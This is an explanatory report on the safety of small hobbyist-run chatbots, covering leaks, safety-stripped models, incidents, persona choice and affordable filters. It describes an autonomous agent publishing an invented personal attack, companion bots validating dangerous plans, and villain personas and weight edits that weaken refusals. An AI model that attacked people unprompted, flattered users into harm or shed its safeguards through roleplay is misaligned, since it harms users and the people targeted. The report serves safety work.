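The leak may have hurt nobody, since it contained no usernames or personal information. But people tell such bots things they have told no one else, and a blackmailer could use a leak that included names. The roleplays are a separate problem that better security would not have solved, because the same conversations would have continued unseen if the owners had closed the debugging page.

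Two servers used for sexual roleplay show that this can happen on a very small service, and that an owner who looked through one day's messages might well have found it. They are not enough to establish how often it happens on hobby bots in general.

### A flaw in the runtime

The llama.cpp leaks came from a setting that the servers' owners could have changed, but in 2026 Ollama's users faced a fault in the program itself. *Bleeding Llama*, published by the security company Cyera on 5 May 2026, revealed that anyone who could reach an Ollama server could read part of its memory without a password. That memory might include system prompts, users' messages and the keys to other online services.

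NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, adds that the memory could contain the conversations of other people using the server at the time. The flaw affected Ollama versions before 0.17.1. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet but did not explain how it counted them. Neither document names a victim.

Sources disagree about Ollama's default setting, which affects who is to blame. According to Cyera, Ollama accepts connections from other machines unless someone changes the setting. NIST's entry and SentinelLABS both say that by default only the owner's computer can connect. If NIST and SentinelLABS are right, outsiders could attack a home server directly only after its owner had opened it to other machines. Mira's members would have been safe from such an attack as long as the runtime stayed closed.

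An owner who opened the runtime would share the blame for a leak, but could not have discovered this flaw by testing the bot. Mira might have answered every trial prompt sensibly even though its runtime could expose the contents of its memory. Only the program's developers could fix the flaw for everyone. The owner then had to notice the announcement and install the update, which an unpaid person can reasonably do if the news reaches them.

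### How common safety-modified models are, and what they agree to

Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories (folders of published model files) for safety-modified models on Hugging Face, less than half a percent of the models on the site in September 2025. More recent figures from NPR suggest rapid growth, with the number of models on Hugging Face altered by one popular technique rising from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026.

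The 8,608 repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of people who downloaded them may be smaller, because one person may download the same model several times, for instance whenever they rent a new machine. The repository count is also uncertain because Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so it may include models that someone adapted for storytelling without trying to remove their refusals.

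Many of these models would suit a bot like Mira. The most common size was about eight billion parameters, and more than half of the repositories contained files in the format that llama.cpp reads. Companies seldom rent such models out. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many suppliers. Some companion websites advertise "uncensored" chats, but most people who want a specific safety-modified model have to run it themselves or find someone to run it for them.

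Sokhansanj then sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified models with 80.0%. The gap was especially wide for requests for harmful instructions, such as how to write a phishing message, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It was smallest for requests that invited prejudice. Small modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones, so choosing a model small enough to run on a home graphics card is not a reliable safeguard.

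The lower figure is based on only five models. One of them, a version of Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests also tested rules specific to China, on subjects such as social stability, and ordinary models answered these fairly often. Neither problem is large enough to account for the difference between modified and unmodified models.

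Given these results, a safety-modified model that a hobbyist picks so that Mira can play a convincing villain will probably also help a member write a scam message, which the owner never wanted. But Sokhansanj's requests were mostly about topics like fraud, disinformation and breaking the law, so his results don't show how the models would treat a lonely teenager who wants to flirt. He also did not ask the models to play a character.

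Download counts don't measure how much harm modified models have caused. Someone who uses a modified model alone to write horror stories adds as much to the count as someone who offers one to 300 strangers. NPR's examples of actual use are mostly anecdotes, including social media users who said they had generated pornography and a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have researched explosives. None of the examples involves a hobbyist's public chatbot.

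### Bots that made the news

News reports and incident records describe a few bots in much more detail. Three well-known ones were each run by a single person or an unknown owner, but there is no proof that any of them used a downloaded model.

In 2020 an account called thegentlemetre posted about once a minute on AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum with more than 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that the account posted for more than a week before anyone exposed it. A reader wondered how one person could write so many long posts so quickly, and the software engineer Philip Winston recognised the style of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, the bot wrote about suicide, among other subjects, and some of its posts received hundreds of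 upvotes.

The bot got its text from Philosopher AI, a website whose developer rented access to GPT-3 and did not allow automated use of the site. The 311 Institute says the posts stopped after the developer learned of the bot and blocked it, and it describes most of them as harmless. People discussing suicide may have believed they were hearing from another person, but none of these accounts identifies anyone who was hurt. The AI Incident Database lists the bot's deployer as unknown.

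Because the owner rented the model, someone outside Reddit could stop the bot without knowing who owned it. If the owner had downloaded a model instead, only Reddit or the owner could have stopped it.

Neuro-sama is an animated character that plays games and talks to viewers on the live-streaming service Twitch. Its creator, a programmer known as Vedal, added speech in December 2022. During its first few streams, a viewer asked about the Holocaust and it answered, "I'm not sure if I believe it." It also said that women's rights did not exist. Vedal told Kotaku that the character was trying to be witty about whatever viewers brought up (*AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust*, 2023). He had responded by strengthening the filters and selecting training data by hand, and a team of moderators now checked everything it said.

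Twitch still suspended Neuro-sama's channel for two weeks in January 2023. Kotaku's *AI VTuber Banned for Hateful Conduct Now Undistinguishable From Real Twitch Stars* (2023) reported that the stated reason was "hateful conduct" and that Vedal did not know which remark had caused it. The new filters may have missed something, or Twitch may have been reacting to an older clip. Kotaku also observed that many viewers watched hoping Neuro-sama would go off script, so making it completely safe might lose its owner part of the audience.

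Vedal confirmed that Neuro-sama used a large language model but would not give details. The channel's Twitch page lists one high-end home graphics card and includes a request for help to "drown out the sound of my gpu when i sleep". This suggests that the model ran at home, but it doesn't prove that Vedal had downloaded it. The channel later became one of the most subscribed on Twitch, so only its early months resemble a hobby.

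The third bot is MJ Rathbun, an agent that published a post in February 2026 accusing the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as fact. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that he could not trace the agent's owner because anyone can run such an agent on a personal computer without registering it.

In a later statement, published in The Shamblog's *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), the owner described an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a free program, and switched between several models from several providers so that no company could see everything it did. This suggests the models were rented, though the owner named none of them and one may have been downloaded. When the agent reported new comments, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". When it mentioned the angry reaction to its post,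 the owner told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh cannot be sure that this account is true. He gives odds of 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that its owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. If the owner directed or approved the attack, the owner is clearly at fault. If the agent acted without instruction or approval, the owner failed to supervise it, which required no technical skill because anyone can read a blog post and take it down.

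| Bot | Who ran it | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| thegentlemetre, 2020 | Unknown | Rented, through another service | Posed as a person, including in discussions of suicide |
| GPT-4chan's bots, 2022 | Yannic Kilcher | Downloaded and fine-tuned | Posted more than 30,000 messages on a hateful forum without disclosure |
| Neuro-sama, 2022–2023 | Vedal | Undisclosed, possibly run at home | Doubted the Holocaust; Twitch suspended the channel |
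| Two roleplay servers, 2025 | Unknown, possibly individuals | Downloaded | Exposed private chats, some about sex with fictional children |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | An anonymous individual | Probably rented | Published a personal attack on a volunteer |

Of the cases in the table, only MJ Rathbun has a named victim, Shambaugh, who called the attack on his reputation "ineffectual" but thought it would work on someone more vulnerable. The table also gives little support to the idea that downloaded models are the main problem. Thegentlemetre and MJ Rathbun ran on rented models that a company could in principle have monitored, but other internet users noticed the trouble. In both cases, the owner had let a bot post in public without anyone checking it, which is the owner's decision whether the model is downloaded or runs on a company's servers.

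### What nobody has counted

No study has measured how much harm hobby chatbots cause per bot, per user or per conversation. SentinelLABS counted machines, Sokhansanj counted repositories and downloads, and incident databases count reported cases. These counts cover different things, so dividing one by another would not give a rate of harm. The number of hobby chatbots open to the public is also unknown.

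A direct study of harm from hobby bots would have to be large. If one bot in a thousand seriously harmed someone each year, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 bots for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They would also need permission to read private conversations, and the owners who agreed would probably be more careful than those who refused.

Discord could produce a rough figure more easily. It knows which bots can read messages, and it receives users' complaints. If it published the number of small bots and of serious complaints about them each year, people could at least compare years, though the figures would leave out anyone who did not complain.

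Most of the incidents came to light because the bot spoke in public. If Mira spent months flirting with a fourteen-year-old in private messages, neither scans nor journalists would find it. The only records might be in the teenager's Discord account and a log that Mira's owner had never opened.

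## Whether the choice of persona changes the risk

If a chatbot flirts with a fourteen-year-old, one likely reason is that its owner gave it a flirtatious persona. The owner chooses the bot's name, gender and apparent age, and whether it claims to be human, is open to romance, resembles a real person or remembers earlier conversations. These choices can affect both how people treat the bot and how the model answers them.

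### Gender, name and voice

In ConvAbuse, Cercas Curry and colleagues compared the abuse that their three chatbots received. Alana v2, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than ELIZA, which had only a female-sounding name, or CarbonBot, which had no gender. People were more likely to insult the intelligence of the other two. ConvAbuse suggests that a name alone may not evoke strong gender stereotypes.

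Comparing the three bots can't show whether persona changes the risk, because they differed in too many other ways. Each had a different purpose. ELIZA's conversations date from 2002 to 2007, about a decade before Alana's, and the keyword search did not cover CarbonBot. The comparison also included no male bot.

In *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) analysed logs from nine chatbots. Three appeared on screen as women, three as men and one as a robot. The other two, one male and one female, had no body. People swore more at the female bots than at the male ones and directed more sexual attention at them, both openly and by implication. The bot's gender affected how people talked more than what they talked about.

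Mira's owner can therefore expect a young woman's picture and voice to attract more sexual messages. Neither study shows how many more, or whether removing the picture would reduce them on a server where members already think of Mira as a woman.

### Seeming human

Researchers who analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments when the bot behaved in a more humanlike way. They only observed the conversations, and they warn that the results cannot establish causation. The comments might instead make the bot seem more humanlike, because Cleverbot reuses what earlier users typed. Someone who makes a sexual remark may get back a line that a person once wrote in answer to a similar remark, and that line will sound human.

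*The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that partly suggest the opposite. In the first, 175 people used either a humanlike service bot or a plain one. Both bots worked properly, and people were no more frustrated or aggressive with one than with the other. In the second, with 201 people, both bots made a series of errors. People became frustrated and some became aggressive, especially those who were naturally impulsive.

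In the second experiment, errors were more frustrating when the bot seemed human, but people were also more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. People who turned aggressive were less likely to use highly offensive words if the bot seemed human.

Differences in study design may explain much of the conflict. TU Dresden's *Stupid computer!* (2024), a press release about the experiments, says the humanlike bot had a name, a gender and a picture, and wrote in a very friendly tone with emojis. These features were mostly superficial, whereas the Cleverbot researchers looked at how human the bot's behaviour seemed. The experimental bot also gave people a reason to be angry because it kept failing them. Cleverbot's users had no task for it to fail at, and many were probably talking to it for fun. People who know they are in an experiment may also behave better than anonymous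 visitors to a website.

Both results could therefore be right. A friendly face may soften people's anger at mistakes, while a convincing conversation may encourage those who want to provoke or seduce the bot. Mira is a companion, not a help desk, so the Cleverbot result is probably more relevant, though it is the weaker evidence.

Rosenberg quotes Darius Kazemi as saying that he made his Twitter bots seem inhuman so that a bad remark would hurt less. None of these studies tests this idea, but it is plausible. A cruel remark is easier to dismiss from a program that shuffles words than from Mira, which has asked about someone's day for months. Kazemi could also make his bots seem inhuman more easily than Mira's owner can, since most of them did not talk to people directly.

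Attachment is another reason for caution. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) cites research on the companion app Replika in which users who saw it as humanlike were more attached to it, sometimes to the point of dependence. Replika's messages sometimes described worries it claimed to have. Some users took this as a sign of a balanced relationship, but others felt they had a troubled companion to look after.

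There is less evidence about memory. Companion apps often behave differently once an account has a history, so Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had simulated users build up a history with Replika before testing it. They did not run the same tests without that history, so their results cannot show whether memory made the replies worse. The main argument for giving Mira no memory is privacy, because the bot would then have no stored conversations to leak.

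### What playing a role does to a model

The persona also affects how the model answers. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, a model the size of Mira's, each to play a different character. They then sent each version a standard set of harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of them, and the character versions refused 74.8% on average.

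Versions that played villains refused harmful requests least often. The one playing Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5%, while those playing Queen Catherine and Stephen Hawking refused 94% and 88.9%. Refusal rates fell less in other models. Across ten characters, the average refusal rate for the standard requests fell from 99.0% to 88.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 99.4% to 93.1% for Gemma 2 9B.

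Part of this damage is avoidable. Zhao and colleagues developed a training method that picks out the examples most likely to weaken safety for a given character and keeps the model's behaviour on those examples close to that of the original model. With this method, the Llama characters refused 92.5% of the requests and played their roles about as well as without it. The method is useful to people who train and publish role-play models, but an owner who downloads one may not be able to tell whether they used anything like it.

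Mira's owner wrote a prompt instead of changing the weights, which probably does less harm. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B 275 different roles through its system prompt and asked it harmful questions. The model was more likely to answer harmfully when its internal activity had moved away from its usual assistant pattern. The role itself also mattered, because the model gave more harmful answers as a "demon" than as an "angel", even though both roles moved it about equally far from the assistant.

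*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with a persona at first answered more harmful requests, and refused more harmless ones, than the same models without a persona. In longer conversations, they refused more of the harmful requests and became more like the models without one. This suggests that the effects of a badly chosen character may fade during a long chat, which is reassuring, but also that Mira's owner should not count on a rule in the persona to keep working.

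A persona can make a model safer too. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling models to act as a "Safety Monitor" raised the share of manipulative requests they refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. About three in ten requests still worked, though, and few people would want to chat with that persona on Discord. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that negative personas make models significantly more toxic, while positive ones protect them only a little.

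### Characters on company platforms

Most evidence about characters that ordinary people write comes from company websites. On Character.AI, for example, users create characters for other users to talk to, and most creators write very little. Lee and Joseph found that only 4% of characters had the long definition the site allows, so many consist of little more than a name and an opening line.

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) tested 16 AI character platforms in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*. They put 5,000 difficult questions to 100 popular characters on each platform, 50 per character, and then repeated the test with 100 other characters. An automatic judge, which they checked against human ratings, rated 65.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with an average of 17.7% for ten ordinary models with no character to play.

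The 65.1% is not an estimate for hobby bots, because it comes from services where a member of the public writes the character but the company chooses the model and often trains it to stay in role and be less restrained. Mira's owner can use an ordinary open-weight model instead. All the ordinary models scored below 25%, including Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as Mira's model. Other hobbyists may do worse than the companies. Graphika, which studies online communities, describes groups on Reddit, 4chan and Discord whose members help each other build characters and get around models' safeguards.

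The differences between characters on the same platform are more useful to a hobbyist. Wei and colleagues compared each character's share of unsafe answers with its platform's average.

| Feature of the character | Less safe than average | Safer than average |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Cruel, vain or corrupt: about 13 points worse | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic: about 10 points better |
| Occupation | Villain, criminal or sex worker: over 15 points worse | Conventional jobs such as doctor or teacher |
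| Relationship to the user | Enemy: 8 points worse; lover: 7 points worse | Friend: 4 points better; acquaintance: 5 points better |
| Feelings about the user | Dislike: 5 points worse | Liking: 2 points better |
| Apparent age | Teenagers and adults: close to average | Child: 10 points better |
| Gender | Male and female: close to average | Gender does not apply: 4 points better |

These are correlations, and the features overlap. For example, child characters may look safer partly because the platforms do not let them produce adult content. Still, based on the table, gender seems to affect the messages a bot receives much more than the answers it gives.

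On all nine platforms with a setting that permits adult content, characters allowed to produce it gave more unsafe answers than other characters, and the difference was statistically reliable on five. Wei and colleagues did not count sexual answers against these characters, so the extra unsafe answers were on other subjects. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still failed 46% of the questions about it.

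Platform mattered more than personality. Changing a humble character to a cruel one raised the share of unsafe answers by about 23 percentage points, while the gap between the safest and least safe platforms was about 41 points. The comparison is rough because different platforms attract different characters, but it suggests that the model and its training usually matter more than the persona. This supports giving developers a larger share of the responsibility. The persona's effect is still large enough that owners shouldn't ignore it, since they can change it by editing a few words.

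### Why a friendly character is not enough

Most of Wei and colleagues' questions are outright requests for something harmful. A distressed user is in a different situation and may get little protection from a friendly character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI characters, a bully, a friend and a therapist, with users in crisis. A conversation counted as highly harmful if it contained at least five warning signs. Depending on the user's profile, 30% to 100% of conversations met that standard when the user was having dangerous thoughts, and 70% to 100% did when the user was making plans. The therapist and the friend were in the same range as the bully, though there were only ten conversations per combination.

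Juneja and Lomidze's test of Replika suggests how warmth can cause harm. They simulated nine at-risk users, including some with depression or an eating disorder, and judged 15.2% of the chatbot's 1,674 replies harmful. The share rose to 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for what they had eaten. The replies were mostly curious or caring and almost never disapproving, so Replika often went along with things a good friend would have questioned.

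Choosing a different persona may not change the risk. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes a study of more than 35,000 Replika reviews, including over 800 complaints of harassment or other unwanted behaviour. Users reported sexual advances whether they had set the bot up as a partner, a sibling or a mentor. These complaints show that calling a bot a mentor doesn't guarantee it will behave like one, but they don't show how often the problem occurs, because people who write reviews are not typical users.

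All these results come from company apps, whose models a hobbyist can't inspect. But Mira's owner could easily make the same mistake by writing that Mira always takes the user's side.

### Mira's persona, line by line

Suppose the owner first wrote Mira to be as appealing as possible. The left column below shows that version, and the next column shows a safer one.

| First version | Rewritten line | Reason for the change | What Mira loses |
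|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Mira, a young woman." Her picture is a photograph. | "You are Mira, a robot who keeps a lighthouse." The picture is a drawing of the lighthouse. | Bots that look or sound female attract more sexual messages | A face for members to imagine |
| "You are 17." | "You are an old machine and were never a child." | If a user turns the chat sexual, the character will not be a minor | The sense that Mira is the teenagers' own age |
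| "You are a real person. Never admit to being a bot." | "If anyone asks, say that you are a computer program." | The lie encourages attachment and protects nobody | The illusion |
| "You talk exactly like" a named singer. | "Do not imitate real people." | The singer never agreed to it | The singer's fans |
| "You love to flirt, but never with anyone under 18." | "You do not flirt with anyone, whatever age they say they are." | Mira cannot check ages, and romantic characters gave more unsafe answers | Members who came for romance |
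| "You remember everyone and feel sad when they leave." | "You are glad when people visit and don't mind when they go." The owner also stores no memories. | Private details could leak, and guilt may keep people talking | Running jokes and a feeling of being known |
| "You always take the user's side." | "You are kind, but you say so when something sounds like a bad idea." | Replika's sympathy often went along with dangerous plans | Some of Mira's warmth |
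| No rule about danger | "Stop playing a part if someone may be in danger. Never help anyone hurt or cheat people, even in a story." | An explicit safety role increases refusals | Darker stories |

Mira keeps its name because the ConvAbuse comparison gives little reason to think that a name alone changes the risk much. Members may go on calling Mira "she", since people also guess a bot's gender from how it writes.

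The evidence is weakest for the line about real people. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion chats with characters based on real celebrities, athletes and K-pop musicians, and ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, says that celebrity chatbots appeal to children. That shows such bots are appealing, but not that a likeness makes a bot's replies worse. The better reason for the line is that the singer would have to answer for what Mira said.

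The line against flirting has the most support. It became more important when Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, because some of them may now look for companions on small servers like Mira's. Characters on company platforms often broke the same rule, so the owner should also close private chats.

The rewritten Mira, a kindly lighthouse robot, will probably be less popular. Wei and colleagues found that popular characters gave more unsafe answers than others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically reliable on eight. Of the ten most popular characters in Lee and Joseph's data, four greet the user with an insult or a threat. One of these, "Alice the Bully", had 259 million chats. Mira's owner doesn't earn money from messages, so getting fewer of them wouldn't reduce the owner's income.

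An owner who wants a villain faces a harder choice. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models good at ordinary conversation are often poor at playing villains. They play a patient schemer as someone who merely loses his temper, probably because safety training discourages deceit more strongly than aggression. GLM-4.6 played villains best in that test, but it is far too large for a home graphics card. A hobbyist might therefore be tempted to use a model whose safety training has been weakened, but it would be safer to accept a clumsier villain and keep it in a channel for adults.

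Nobody has tested this particular prompt. In the interview that Rosenberg quotes, Kazemi advised the makers of Tay to generate a huge number of messages, skim as many as possible and redesign the bot to avoid the bad ones. Mira's owner could test the prompt by sending the same messages to both versions and comparing the replies. If the rewrite cut bad replies from 10% to 5%, the owner would need about 430 replies from each version to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Reading them would take roughly two and a half hours.

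## Which safeguards one person can run, and how well they work

Late one night, a member of the server that hosts the chatbot Mira types "i dont really want to be here anymore". The member may be tired of the server or the town, or may be suicidal. Mira's owner, who is about to go to bed, can use about ten safeguards to handle messages like this. Most are free but take time, and researchers have tested several on models of Mira's size.

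### Who can send a message, and how many

Access control determines whether the message reaches Mira. Setting the permitted channels and roles in the front end takes a few minutes. The owner should also keep the runtime closed to outsiders, and can check this by trying to open its address from a phone on mobile data.

Closing the runtime to the public is free and keeps strangers out, however badly the model behaves. But an access list can't stop a fourteen-year-old whose role already grants access.

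A rate limit is a counter in the front end that cuts a member off after a set number of messages. Mira's members send about 17 a day on average, so a limit of 60 would not affect most of them. It would prevent one person from tying up the graphics card all night, and it might interrupt an unhealthy attachment, though nobody seems to have tested that on a hobby bot. The notice that tells a member to come back tomorrow should include a helpline, because the people who write most may be the ones in trouble.

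Some owners also clear the bot's memory of a conversation after a while. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. In its tests, ten models played companions to simulated users who tried to draw out harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations turned unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations.

However, a seven-turn conversation gives a model seven chances to go wrong. If every reply carried the same independent risk of 9.8%, about half of these conversations would have failed. The result is therefore a good reason to check every reply, but it doesn't show that replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Resetting a bot that has started to behave oddly is still sensible, and skuqre promises to do this when a member reports the problem.

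### How a filter labels a message

The simplest input check compares each message with a list of forbidden words. It needs no extra hardware, but it flags people who swear in frustration and misses abuse that uses ordinary words.

Cercas Curry and colleagues measured how well several kinds of filter recognised abuse in their chatbot conversations. They scored each filter with F1, which combines recall, the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, and precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

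F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Flagging every message gives perfect recall but poor precision. Cercas Curry and colleagues calculated F1 separately for abusive and other messages, then averaged the two. Random guessing scored 32%, the word list 55% and Perspective, a commercial tool, 74%. The best filter, a small language model they trained on the same kind of conversations, scored 89%.

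A word list is still worth using on Mira's own replies. *Ethical bot-making* points out that people forgive a bot more readily for accidentally implying something nasty than for repeating a slur.

A guard model can detect harm that doesn't depend on particular words. The front end inserts the message into a template, and the guard model returns a label. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that the Qwen3Guard models use three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. They also name a category of harm and, when checking a reply, indicate whether it was a refusal. Other guard models return only a verdict. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, scores "safe" and "unsafe" and returns the label with the higher score.

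In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compare their guard model of the same name with many other open guard models. The table gives some of their results. All scores are F1 for harmful text. The first two come from Aegis 2.0, an English test set, and the third from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot.

| Guard model | Parameters | Requests | Replies | ToxicChat | Typical delay |
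|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 82% | 80% | 51% | 14 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 86% | 77% | 53% | 17 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 85% | 82% | 55% | 37 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 73% | 61% | 18% | 21 ms |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | 85% | 81% | 61% | 15 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86% | 84% | 58% | 153 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76% | 64% | 30% | 63 ms |
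| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 71% | 63% | 26% | 86 ms |

A guard model's size makes little difference to its score. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores almost as well as a version 13 times larger, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) found much the same on six English tests. The small version takes up 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a card with 8 gigabytes of memory could probably hold it alongside a compressed Mira. An eight-billion-parameter guard model would leave almost no room for Mira. Even the slowest model in the table takes a fraction of a second, though a home computer may be slower than the test machine.

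An owner with weaker hardware could use the model described in *GLiGuard* (2026), which has 0.3 billion parameters. It came within 1.7 percentage points of the best average score for recognising harmful requests.

The languages a guard model supports may matter more than its size. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on Russian and English, while the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists support for 119 languages and dialects. An owner whose members chat in Polish should test either model on some Polish messages before relying on it.

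Scores from different evaluations are hard to compare. Oblakov and colleagues gave the largest Qwen3Guard 58% on ToxicChat, but *OpenGuardrails* gave it 69% on a strict setting and 83% on a loose one. The strict setting, which counts "controversial" messages as harmful, did better on another test, scoring 91% to the loose setting's 76%. Neither setting is better on both tests, so the owner has to decide how to handle borderline messages.

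How much a moderation model flags also depends on its list of categories. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three moderation models on the same therapy dialogues. Two flagged 1% and 2% of the material, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, mostly because its categories of unsafe content include specialised advice. If Mira's owner used Llama Guard 3 unchanged, a member's question about a sore knee might trigger an alarm. The owner can set the front end to ignore flags in that category.

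An owner can also write the categories a guard model uses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open guard models that label text according to any policy they are given. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that they have no default policy, so the owner has to write one. TechInformed reports that the smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mira would need a second card to run it. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard also accepts custom categories, according to *TRACE* (2026), and is a more realistic choice for a home computer.

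Filter mistakes may affect some members more than others. Bergman and colleagues cite research showing that filters can wrongly flag mentions of someone's identity, or text in African American English, as toxic. An owner who automatically bans people after three flags could ban someone for their dialect.

### What a good filter does to 5,000 messages

Suppose 2% of Mira's daily messages are harmful, and the owner installs a filter with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages.

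| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 245 | 4,655 | 4,900 |
| All messages | 335 | 4,665 | 5,000 |

Only 90 of the 335 flags are correct, a precision of 27%. The filter is good, but harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false flags than correct ones.

The F1 for harmful messages is 41%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same filter would score 92%. An owner therefore can't use a published F1 to predict how a filter will score on their server unless the test had about the same proportion of harmful messages. This effect may partly explain why every guard model in the table scored so much lower on ToxicChat, where most messages are harmless.

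Reading 335 flags at ten seconds each takes 56 minutes a day. If Mira refused to answer flagged messages, she would ignore nearly one harmless message per member per day, and people would soon complain.

The owner could make the filter less sensitive. If it caught 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would flag 119 messages a day, 59% of them harmful, and reading them would take 20 minutes. But it would miss 30 harmful messages a day instead of 10. A reasonable compromise is to refuse only messages in the worst categories, such as sexual content about children, and use the other flags to decide what to read.

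A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic but not guaranteed. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* tested a supervising system that wrongly flagged 5.1% of appropriate companion conversations. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had a false-alarm rate of 26.8% across all of its makers' tests, which would give Mira's owner about 1,300 false alarms a day. Ordinary chat should produce fewer, because many of those tests use harmless questions about dangerous subjects. An owner should still count the flags for a week before acting on them automatically.

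### Rules in the system prompt

The message now reaches the model, together with the system prompt. Adding a safety rule to that prompt takes a minute and needs no extra hardware, but how well the rule works depends heavily on the model.

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, sent 100 plainly dangerous requests to 15 models, with and without a four-sentence prompt telling them to be careful and avoid harmful content. The prompt reduced the average share of unsafe replies from 25% to 16%. The share fell from almost half to 10% for Mistral 7B, whose developer had written the prompt, but rose from 69% to 73% for Dolly v2. All these models are now old, and the test did not check whether the prompt also made them refuse harmless requests.

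Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did check. They tried many safety prompts on 13 models, ten of them open-weight. A prompt can make a model refuse more dangerous requests in two ways. It can help the model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it can simply make the model readier to refuse. Signal detection theory separates the two:

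d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

When the prompts went from vague advice to explicit rules with a default for doubtful cases, the average c, which measures reluctance to refuse, fell from 0.506 to 0.363. The average d′, which measures how well a model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, hardly changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. These averages imply that a typical model's refusal rate rose from 75% to 80% for dangerous requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% for harmless ones.

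For Mira, that would mean refusing five more of the day's 100 harmful messages and up to 61 more of the 4,900 harmless ones. The second number would probably be lower in practice, because many of the harmless requests in the test looked dangerous. Still, a stricter prompt mostly makes the chatbot more cautious, so members get more unnecessary refusals.

A refusal is often too harsh a response from a companion chatbot. Prompts that told the models to ask a question when the user's intention was unclear raised the share of such answers from 32% to 47%. For example, a good reply to the message sent at 11:40 p.m. would be "What do you mean by 'here'?"

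An overly supportive prompt can also make a chatbot less safe. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) compared a basic prompt with a moderately supportive one and a strongly validating one. Replies were equally safe with the first two but significantly less safe with the third. Qwen and DeepSeek were among the models with large drops in safety, and the drops were particularly large when users talked about loneliness or drugs. This supports rewriting the line that told Mira always to take the user's side.

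### When a message may be about suicide

Small open models usually respond when a message hints at suicide. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, wrote 840 short messages based on questionnaires about depression and anxiety and sent them to eight models, including the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When a message suggested suicidal thoughts, every model recommended some kind of professional help almost every time. Llama suggested a therapist more often than a helpline, although a therapist is less useful to someone who needs help late at night.

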